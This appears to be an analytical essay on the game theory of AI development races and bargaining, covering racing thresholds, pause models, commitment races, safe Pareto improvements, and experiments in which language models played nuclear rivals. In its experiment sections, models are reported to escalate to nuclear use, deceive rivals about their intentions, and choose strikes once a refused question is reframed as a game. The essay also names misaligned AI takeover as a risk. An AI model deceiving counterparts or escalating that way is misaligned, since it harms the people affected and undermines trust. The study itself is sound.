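- π is the chance that it is safe.
- D is the loss each side suffers if it is not.
- S is the share of V that goes to the follower.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. The follower doesn't pay the development cost, I, but faces the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D.

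A would rather deploy first than let B do so if the leader's payoff is the larger. The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so this happens when V is above

I / [(1 − 2S)π].

Deploying brings A an expected profit only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to be above

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

For deployment to benefit A and B taken together, the sum of their payoffs has to be positive. The disaster then counts twice, and V must be above

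[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π.

With I = 1, π = 0.85, D = 10 and S = 0, the three thresholds are 1.18, 2.94 and 4.71. Suppose V is 2. A expects to lose 0.8 if it deploys and 1.5 if B does, so A deploys. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then lose nothing.

Tan calls the range between 1.18 and 2.94 the "suicide region", because a rational side deploys there even though it expects a loss. A worse disaster widens the range. If D is 100, the threshold for an expected profit rises to 18.8, while the threshold for deploying first stays at 1.18. With V at 2, A then expects to lose 14.3 by deploying and 15 by waiting, so it still deploys.

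In Tan's view, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive. The more destructive the war would be, the more the state gains by holding back.

### Giving the loser a share

A larger share for the follower makes coming second less frightening. The table uses the same numbers as before and varies only S.

| Follower's share | A would rather deploy than follow if V is above | A expects a profit if V is above |
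| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.18 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| 30% | 2.94 | 4.20 |
| 37.5% | 4.71 | 4.71 |

At a share of 37.5%, both sides' thresholds equal the threshold for joint benefit. When V is 4.71, the two sides' payoffs add up to zero, and this share makes them equal, so each side breaks even. A therefore no longer has a reason to deploy before V reaches 4.71.

The share needed is (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D], which is 48% when D is 100 and approaches one half as the disaster gets worse. A small share, such as a tenth, could be valuable as insurance against losing, but here it delays deployment only slightly and leaves the range of loss-making deployments about as wide as before.

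Tan suggests a "windfall clause", proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, which would require whoever makes enormous profits from AI to share them. Its effect on the race depends on who receives the money. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a non-profit foundation with a stake in the company that grows in value as the company succeeds, and an initial $25 billion commitment that includes work on curing diseases. This shares the profits with the public but doesn't make losing the race any less bad for Anthropic or Google. If A gives away 37.5% of V, A deploys once V is above 1.88 when B gets none of that share, compared with 4.71 when B gets all of it.

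Another of Tan's remedies is a penalty that only the deploying side would pay. If that side pays only when its system turns out to be unsafe, the penalty has to be 2D, or 20 in the example, to delay deployment until deploying benefits the two sides together. Nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and no one could collect the penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes a deposit that developers forfeit if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. This deposit could be much smaller than Tan's formula implies. A developer deploying without a certificate would be certain to lose it, rather than losing it only in the 15% of cases that end badly, so a deposit of 3 would deter as much as a penalty of 20.

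A share of the prize would be harder to collect than a deposit, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share.

### The side that thinks itself safer

If A thinks its own AI is safer than B's, A has an additional reason to deploy first, worth D times the difference between the two AIs' chances of being safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium".

Suppose A thinks its own system is 85% likely to be safe and B's is only 80% likely to be. With D = 10 and no share for the follower, the premium is 0.5, and A will deploy if V is above 0.59, compared with 1.18 without the premium. If A thinks B's system is only 75% likely to be safe, it will deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it, to keep B from deploying. The premium grows with D, so those most afraid of a disaster can have the most reason to hurry.

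A and B can both believe that they are the safer side, though at most one of them is right. Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Elon Musk, for instance, presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. That may well be true, but a less careful company could say the same just as sincerely.

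### What the rival does if you wait

Tan's result depends on assuming that B will deploy at the same level of risk if A waits. Tan models a race that is already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given.

Suppose instead that if A waits, B deploys with probability q. If B also waits, both get 0. A's threshold is then (2.5 − 1.5q)/0.85. This equals Tan's 1.18 when q is 1 and 2.06 when q is one half. When q is 0, it is 2.94, and A no longer deploys at a loss.

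The result also changes if B is certain to deploy but would first use the extra time for testing. If that testing raised the chance of safety from 85% to 95%, A would deploy only if V exceeded 2.35. A larger D would then make A more patient. D cancels out of A's decision only if A's waiting affects neither whether B deploys nor how safely B does so.

In the tables from Abraham and colleagues, c also cancels out if B races. A suffers c whatever it does, so A should race however large c is. But the tables include the case where B restrains, and there A can avoid c by restraining too. Tan's model implies the same response to a rival that is certain to race, but it leaves out the possibility that the rival restrains.

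### Four possible cases

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a state has a reason to hold back even if its rival races. Each state either races or pauses, and the risk of disaster depends only on how safely the winner developed its system. A state that pauses might still win, in which case there is no disaster. On the paper's standard settings, a state that pauses wins 18% of the time against an equally capable rival that races.

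If both states "pause" in the paper's sense, one of them still ends up with superintelligence, but safely. The results therefore apply better to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban, although the paper presents them as support for a moratorium.

The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how large the winner's advantage is, how costly a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the race is. The cost, C, is measured against the value of winning safely, so if C is 5, losing control is five times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four cases:

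- **Preemption:** both states race, and this is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust:** either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable, as in the assurance game.
- **Safe harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the state behind it races.

The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states when the loser of the race gets nothing.

| Risk of disaster if the winner raced | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
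| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how much luck affects which side wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas one side always wins. A higher σ makes a pause easier, because the more luck matters, the less a state gains by cutting corners.

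The first two rows use the paper's assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5%. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about as bad as extinction, and the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome in an earlier survey was 31%. The 15% figure is reasonable given those results, but the surveys asked about AI in general, so they don't measure how much risk racing would add. In the last two rows, where the risk is 30%, trusting rivals can agree to pause more easily, but distrustful ones are more likely to race, because in this model a state that accepts more risk also gains more speed.

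The subversion case arises only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the risk at 15% and σ at 0.1. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. If C is above about 3.6, both pause. Two equal rivals would still need to trust each other at those values of C, so a clear lead can make a joint pause easier.

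Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly regard a loss of control over AI as harmful, citing opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not a willingness to give up a lead. The United States put the phrase "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan in July 2025.

### The case against racing

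In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for the sake of argument, most of the assumptions that lead people to favour racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it, and that others are racing. They argue that racing would still be against a country's own interests because of the dangers it adds. Misaligned AI could take over, the winner could misuse AI that it does control, or a rival could start a preventive war. Successive disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems without any single disaster. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reader who rejects one still has to consider the others.

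Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified if the opponent was certain to race. They think this certainty is implausible, and that a country's choice influences its opponent's. In the first table above, suppose B will race if A races, and will restrain with probability r if A restrains. A's expected payoff is then 3 + 3r from restraint and 5 from racing. A should restrain if r is above two-thirds, even though the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. The argument fails if B has to choose before it can see what A has done.

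A more difficult objection is that going slowly may not make AI safer. Supporters of racing say that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. The later models all assume that going slowly does make AI safer. In Tan's, the chance of safety rises with time spent on research, and in the others, racing creates the risk. If extra time added little safety, rivals who held back would give up just as much for much less benefit.

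### How to tell which model is right

The models imply different responses from rivals if one developer visibly slowed down. If its closest rivals kept up their pace and took the same risks, Tan's assumption would look right, and only a change in the payoffs would help. If they slowed down too, the race would look more like an assurance game. How far the slower developer fell behind would also matter. In the first table, a restrained country's chance of being first falls to 25%. If it fell only to 45%, its rival would gain only 0.4 by racing, and a shared loss of 1 would be enough to make restraint stable.

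Such evidence would be easy to misread, because two developers might slow down after the same accident frightened them both, without either responding to the other. A better test would be whether one company's slowdown, announced for its own reasons, affects a decision that a rival has not yet made. Something close to this test is happening among AI companies.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

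In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

In Tan's model, this promise would remove the main reason to hurry. A developer close to AGI could take its time testing if it knew that its nearest rival would stop and help instead of deploying first. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether the other project was safe and shared its values, and a company that believes itself the safest might never find a project that qualified. The promise also gives little guidance if several companies reach the trigger at about the same time.

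OpenAI's newer principles omit the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This allows for cooperation but doesn't commit the company to drop out of the race.

### Slowing down if others do

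Other companies' statements in 2026 have mostly fit the assurance game. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but that some of them might refuse (The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026)).

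On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "the direction is correct", as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports. Three months earlier, a critic had said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that there was no chance of a slowdown because Musk would never agree to one. Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, however, so his endorsement is only partial evidence against the critic's claim.

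One of Amodei's reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's website. Tan predicts that such "warning shots" will not slow a race unless they change the payoffs, and may speed it up. This incident seems to have changed what company leaders say, which is some evidence against the prediction.

Amodei also disputes how much strategic advantage a slowdown would sacrifice. Discussing a possible international speed limit on AI that improves itself, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If he is right, the payoffs are closer to those in the second table than to those in the first.

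American competition law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down that would give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by its own decision (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Separate decisions could be enough in an assurance game if each company could see what the others were doing, but in a prisoner's dilemma the companies would need a binding agreement, which the plaintiffs say the law forbids.

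Amodei acknowledged in his essay that coordination would raise antitrust problems, and he wanted the government to permit it. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

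### Anthropic's delay as a test

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up for part of the delay, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

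This is a unilateral slowdown, which a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not choose. But Anthropic may not be giving up much. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the companies because each new model costs more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit (UA.News). Anthropic's share price rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, though a broker's favourable rating and the company's addition to a major share index may explain the rise. In the repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is easier to sustain if it has a higher payoff than racing in the meantime.

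Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, and says that only a law can make everyone comply. Hours after his announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before each new level, but they did not announce a matching delay. If OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer now postpones a large training run, that would be some evidence that restraint can spread. If they all use the six weeks to catch up or pull ahead, Anthropic will have less reason to wait next time.

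## Why bargaining can fail through hidden information and clashing demands

Two rivals could fail to reach a deal even if they were evenly matched, expected no shift in power and faced no shared danger. Each might overrate its own chances, or bluff about what it is willing to fight for. Even if they knew everything about each other, they might make demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

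### How much overconfidence a deal can survive

In the model where the winner of an AI race gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, each side will sign only if it gets at least 10^(4p) units, where p is its own estimate of its chance of winning. If A and B each put their own chance at 70%, each needs about 631 units. They can't both be right, but together they need only 1,262 of the 10,000 units, so many deals would satisfy both. If each is 95% sure of winning, each needs about 6,310 units, and no deal is possible because the total of more than 12,600 exceeds the 10,000 available.

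Deals exist as long as each side puts its own chance of winning below about 92.5%, so a deal is possible even if both are quite overconfident. But this result depends on assuming that both sides value resources logarithmically, and so dread ending up with almost nothing.

| How both sides value resources | A deal exists if each puts its own chance of winning below |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithm | 92.5% |
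| Square root | 70.4% |
| Face value, and the race destroys a fifth of the prize | 62.5% |
| Face value, and the race destroys nothing | 50% |

Rivals who worry less about losing everything therefore need much more accurate forecasts to reach a deal.

### Why the two sides might disagree

Fearon asks how rational leaders could both expect to win a war. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If leaders disagree, either they have different information or at least one of them is reasoning badly, perhaps because of nationalism or because war is too complicated to predict. Private information alone doesn't explain a war, though, because the two sides could pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a settlement both prefer to fighting.

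The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates how hidden information can make bargaining fail. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own little-tested army. It repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, which Russia refused because it thought Japan too weak to fight. Japan could not simply correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

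AI makes this problem worse. A government can parade a tank division without weakening it, but it can prove that its AI has found a flaw in a rival's software only by revealing the flaw, which the rival will then fix. Outsiders can't see how good a data centre owner's algorithms are, so the owner could exaggerate their quality or show inspectors a weaker model than its best one. The owner may also be wrong about its own strength, since developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it.

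Sharing secrets might not be enough either, because forecasts of an AI race depend heavily on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Two governments could show each other everything and still both expect to win. Delaney applies both of Fearon's explanations in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* and considers commitment problems the greater danger. That seems right for a race in which everyone can see who is ahead, but less clear when each side thinks it is ahead.

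### Bluffing about the will to fight

War can also start when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost A 0.1. War would cost B 0.1 if B is determined and 0.4 if B is reluctant, and only B knows which it is. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

A determined B will let A have up to 0.6, and a reluctant B up to 0.9. If A demands 0.6, it gets 0.6 for certain. If it demands 0.9, it gets 0.9 from a reluctant B, but a determined B will fight, and war is worth only 0.4 to A. If the two types are equally likely, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.65 on average, so A does better to demand it even though this brings a 50% chance of war.

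B could try to prevent this by saying that it is determined. But a reluctant B would say the same, because convincing A would leave it with 0.4 instead of 0.1, so A learns nothing from the statement. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor. Fearon suggests that this may be why Britain was slow to give Germany a stronger warning.

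A signal is believable only if it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer might not accept. Governments send such signals by mobilising troops, stationing soldiers abroad or staking their reputations at home. A government worried about a rival's AI project might give up profitable chip exports. But the most convincing signals are often those that create a real risk of war, because a state reluctant to fight is less willing to run that risk.

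*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. In the example, A makes the same demand whichever type of B it faces, and war follows only if B happens to be determined. Someone who knew only what A knew could not predict whether war would follow. The theory is therefore better at identifying dangerous situations than at forecasting wars.

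### When both sides know everything

Now suppose that A and B have no secrets and that a court would enforce any agreement they made. In the 10,000-unit model with even odds, both would accept any division that gave each more than 100 units. Each would like 9,800, and the model doesn't determine where they will settle.

In a smaller example, A and B have 100 units to divide, and each can demand either 60 or 40. Each side's payoff is the number of units it expects to get. If both demand 40, they split the total equally. If both demand 60, they fight a war that destroys 60 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 40, so each expects 20. The table gives A's payoff first.

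| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

This is the game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A does better by demanding 60 if it thinks the chance of B also demanding 60 is less than one-third. Both know every number in the table, but neither can work out from it what the other will demand.

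### Commitment races

A can gain by binding itself first, provided B sees this before choosing. If A can no longer accept less than 60, B's best reply is to demand 40. In Chicken, a driver can bind himself by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But both players have this incentive, and if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls this rush to bind oneself first a commitment race.

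Advanced AI could make such races more dangerous by making commitments easier to keep and to prove. A developer could write a commitment into an AI system's code, rather than relying on a person's vow, which can be broken. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both might lock in the demand before either learns that the other has too.

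Kokotajlo points out that moving first depends on whether an agent chose its commitment before learning about the other's, not on which agent committed earlier in time. Agents therefore have reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully or learned much about anyone else. Two AIs might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, one using Nash's formula for fairness and the other using a different one. If they meet years later, each may see the other as a bully, and their commitments will bind both to fight.

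A could defend itself by refusing unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose A thinks 50 each is fair and B insists on 60. If A gives in just under 75% of the time and otherwise fights, B can expect slightly less than 50 from its demand, so it gains nothing by insisting. But if B sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share, the two will still fight about a quarter of the time. A cooling-off period, in which each side could withdraw a commitment after seeing the other's, might also help, but both sides might then race to make the final decision.

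Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes justified much more work on them. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* took the opposite view, but an April 2025 update reports a potentially fatal flaw. The update says the proposed solution might still stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That would help more if A demanded 52 and B demanded 51 than if each demanded 60.

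### Making a clash less destructive

In 2022 the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which let the parties change what happens after a clash without first agreeing on who should get what. They were thinking of people who act through delegates, such as AI systems, and can't predict how the delegates will bargain. In the example, such an improvement could work as follows:

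1. A and B each leave their delegate's demand exactly as it would otherwise have been.
2. Each promises to replace war with a limited contest that destroys 20 units instead of 60, on condition that the other makes the same promise.
3. The delegates make their demands. If the demands are compatible, the promise has no effect.
4. If both delegates demand 60, the sides hold the limited contest. Each gets 40 on average instead of 20.

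Suppose each delegate demands 60 a third of the time. Each side then gets 46.7 on average without the promise and 48.9 with it. The improvement is safe because the promise leaves neither side worse off under any of the four combinations of demands. A and B don't need to agree on what is fair or on how likely a clash is.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who replace a war over territory with a lottery that has the same odds. The lottery would destroy nothing, so making incompatible demands would be worth 50 to each side. But B would then rather make an incompatible demand than settle for 40. If A had expected B to settle, agreeing to the lottery would leave A 10 worse off.

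The limited contest also affects incentives, because a side that demands 60 is now guaranteed at least 40, the same minimum it would get by demanding 40. If both delegates respond by always demanding 60, each side gets 40, less than the 46.7 it could expect with no promise. The method therefore helps only if the demands stay the same. DiGiovanni compares the danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

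Surrogate goals are another form of the same idea. A could design its AI to care slightly more about preventing something that matters to no one, such as a certain pattern appearing on a screen, than about preventing harm to A. Anyone trying to blackmail the AI would then threaten to display the pattern. The AI should concede as much as before, but nobody would be hurt if the blackmailer carried out the threat. DiGiovanni also mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements, but warns that the comparison has limits.

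### A guarantee for agents that can read each other's programs

A safe Pareto improvement works only if both sides adopt the same one, but A and B may disagree about which to adopt. For example, A might want an even lottery, while B wants one that favours B. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents able to read each other's decision procedures can partly avoid this second bargaining problem.

In their framework, each side submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then acts. Being able to read each other's programs does not by itself prevent clashes. In their main example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting, and each wants a different time. Each assistant can use a stubborn program that insists on its favourite time or a flexible one that gives way to a stubborn program. If each expects the other to be flexible, both will use stubborn programs, and the meeting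 won't happen.

One proposal lets each program list outcomes that it would accept instead of a clash. If the two lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both programs. In the example with 100 units, A lists every outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A between 40 and 60. B does the reverse. The only outcome on both lists gives each program 40. A's offer doesn't reward B for being aggressive, because B could have got 40 by giving in.

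An efficient outcome is one on the Pareto frontier. The theorem concerns the payoff that each side gets in the efficient outcome it likes least:

mᵢ = the smallest value of uᵢ(x) among all efficient outcomes x.

In the example, m is 40 for both sides. Under the theorem, whatever program a side planned to use, it can expect to do at least as well by adding these outcomes to its list. If both sides add them, each gets at least m. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher guarantee is possible in general, because the sides' beliefs may give them no reason to offer more.

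The result rests on several assumptions, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain in plainer terms:

- Both sides know how much each of them values every outcome.
- Each can read the other's program and be sure that the other will follow it.
- They choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
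- Each is certain that the other won't bargain harder because of the added offers.

The proof also needs a side to add an outcome to its list whenever it expects to lose nothing by doing so.

Russia and Japan in 1904 would have failed the first condition. Macé and colleagues think they could easily extend the theorem to cover private information, using programs that reveal facts only if the other side does too. This might work for test results, but a program can't easily prove how much its owner is willing to suffer in a war.

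The second condition excludes governments, which have no source code to read. AI negotiators do have code, but each side would need to know how the other's system would have responded to offers that nobody made, and engineers can't yet read this reliably from a neural network. A commitment race breaks the third condition. DiGiovanni says that unpublished work suggests the main argument may hold without that condition, but that this needs more careful checking.

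The argument for the fourth condition is that if A makes its offer only when B doesn't bargain harder, B would lose the offer by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni raises two difficulties. B might decide how hard to bargain by checking whether A uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The algorithm in the 2024 paper also needs reworking, because its unconditional offer invites exploitation.

Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee may be very weak. In the 10,000-unit model, giving everything to B is efficient, so the theorem guarantees A nothing. It protects the parties only from outcomes worse than complete surrender. Mutual annihilation, the example Macé and colleagues give, could be such an outcome, but most wars are not that bad for both sides.

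### Why capable AI systems might still not use these methods

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. A system can be very capable in other ways without reasoning well about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. DiGiovanni finds that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of explanation.

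An early AI, or the people in charge of it, might also make a crude commitment that rules the methods out later. Suppose developers, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, a surviving AI bound by this rule could never adopt surrogate goals, because nobody would be left to approve them. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks it would add very little risk. The risk may be larger, because a misaligned AI could use the exception as cover for changing its goals in other ways.

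An AI may also refuse to take part because it suspects its counterpart has raised its demands. DiGiovanni distinguishes two assurances the AI might want. The first is that the counterpart demands no more than it would if the AI refused to take part. The second is that the counterpart demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the AI would refuse. A counterpart that demands 60% whether or not the AI takes part gives the first assurance. It does not give the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known about the refusal in advance. Researchers have not settled whether the first assurance is enough.

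If the second is necessary, timing matters more. An AI that already has a surrogate goal when it chooses its demands stands to lose from the threats it will face, so it has reason not to demand too much. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule these methods out, and to persuade AI companies to keep them available where this takes little effort.

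### Experiments with language models as rivals

In two experiments from 2026, language models played rivals in a crisis. For *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a peaceful rival, second best if both stayed peaceful, third best if both attacked, and worst if attacked while doing nothing. The games lasted at most ten rounds, but the players usually didn't know this.

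| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
| --- | --- |
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

Across all versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet had no wars in the basic game.

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting players signal and build trust. Some players did try this. GPT-5, for example, proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round earlier. But players could read messages only in later rounds, and most of the reduction in wars happened before anyone had read one. In the first round, 51 wars began in the basic game and 33 in the version with messages, which had only one more war after that. Perhaps the players expected messages to help later,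 or perhaps the mention of communication in the instructions made them more cooperative.

Chupilkin says the game has the basic structure of preventive war, but neither side grows stronger over time, so it tests fear of a surprise attack more than fear of decline. He also cautions that the models' written reasoning does not directly show how they decide, and that the results are not evidence about how states would behave.

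*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more elaborate game, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game made a player's action more aggressive than intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

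At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, an accident escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight kinds of concession the game offered.

The models also misled each other about their intentions, much as Fearon's theory predicts. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation they went further than announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Believable threats did not prevent escalation either. When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

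In every game about a crisis between a rising and a declining power, Payne found that the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the instructions encouraged this by telling at least some players that the opportunity might not come again.

The scoring is a bigger limitation. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and one side's gain was always the other's loss, so conceding brought no reward and no deal could benefit both sides. The game can show how models bluff and misjudge each other, but not whether they would find a Pareto improvement if one existed. The experiment was also small, as Payne acknowledges, and the models are now out of date.

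The wording of the task can matter as much as its rules. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis after nine rounds of escalation and changed only the wording of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a choice when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

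Deadlines had a similarly large effect in Payne's experiment. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, just after Gemini had predicted it would stick to conventional weapons. A government that judged a rival's AI by how it behaved in calm conditions could make the same mistake.

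## How a stronger side could make its promises credible

Two rivals might agree on what division is fair and still not reach a deal, because the side that expects to fall behind doubts that the other will keep its word. Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do now to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They call this strategy restraint. It is meant to protect the United States by making a preventive attack less likely. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

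Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is the power shift problem, in which a state may grow so powerful that any penalty it accepts today no longer deters it. A loss of $1 trillion would hurt the United States now, but if AI made its economy a hundred times larger, the same loss would hurt about as much as losing $10 billion does today. The second is the type shift problem, in which a state's "type", meaning what it privately wants, can change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or a peaceful president may change once domination looks easy. An official's good record is weak evidence of how they would act in that position, because no official has ever held that much power.

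### Signals an aggressive state could imitate

Patell and Guest test several kinds of reassurance in a simple model. A will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless B attacks first. A restrained A would gain nothing by dominating B, but an aggressive A would gain a great deal, and B doesn't know which type A is. Suppose war now would give each side a payoff of −10. Domination would give an aggressive A 60 and B −40. If A gains the advantage and doesn't use it, both sides get 0.

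A might start with a sunk cost, which it pays now regardless of what it does later. Suppose it spends 5 on hospitals abroad to show goodwill. A restrained A would spend 5 to avoid a war in which it would lose 10. But an aggressive A would spend it too, because it could then dominate B and still come out 55 ahead. An aggressive A would prefer war only if the gesture cost more than 70, while a restrained A would pay no more than 10. No amount would deter the aggressive type without also deterring the restrained one, so B learns nothing from the gesture.

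Sunk costs such as mobilising troops can work better as signals in an ordinary crisis, because they bring a risk of war. A state with a decisive advantage faces almost no such risk, so an aggressive state has more reason than a restrained one to buy time.

An installment cost, which A pays later, fails for the same reason. The standard example is the upkeep of a military base in an allied country. A pays the same amount whether or not it dominates B, so the cost has no effect on its choice.

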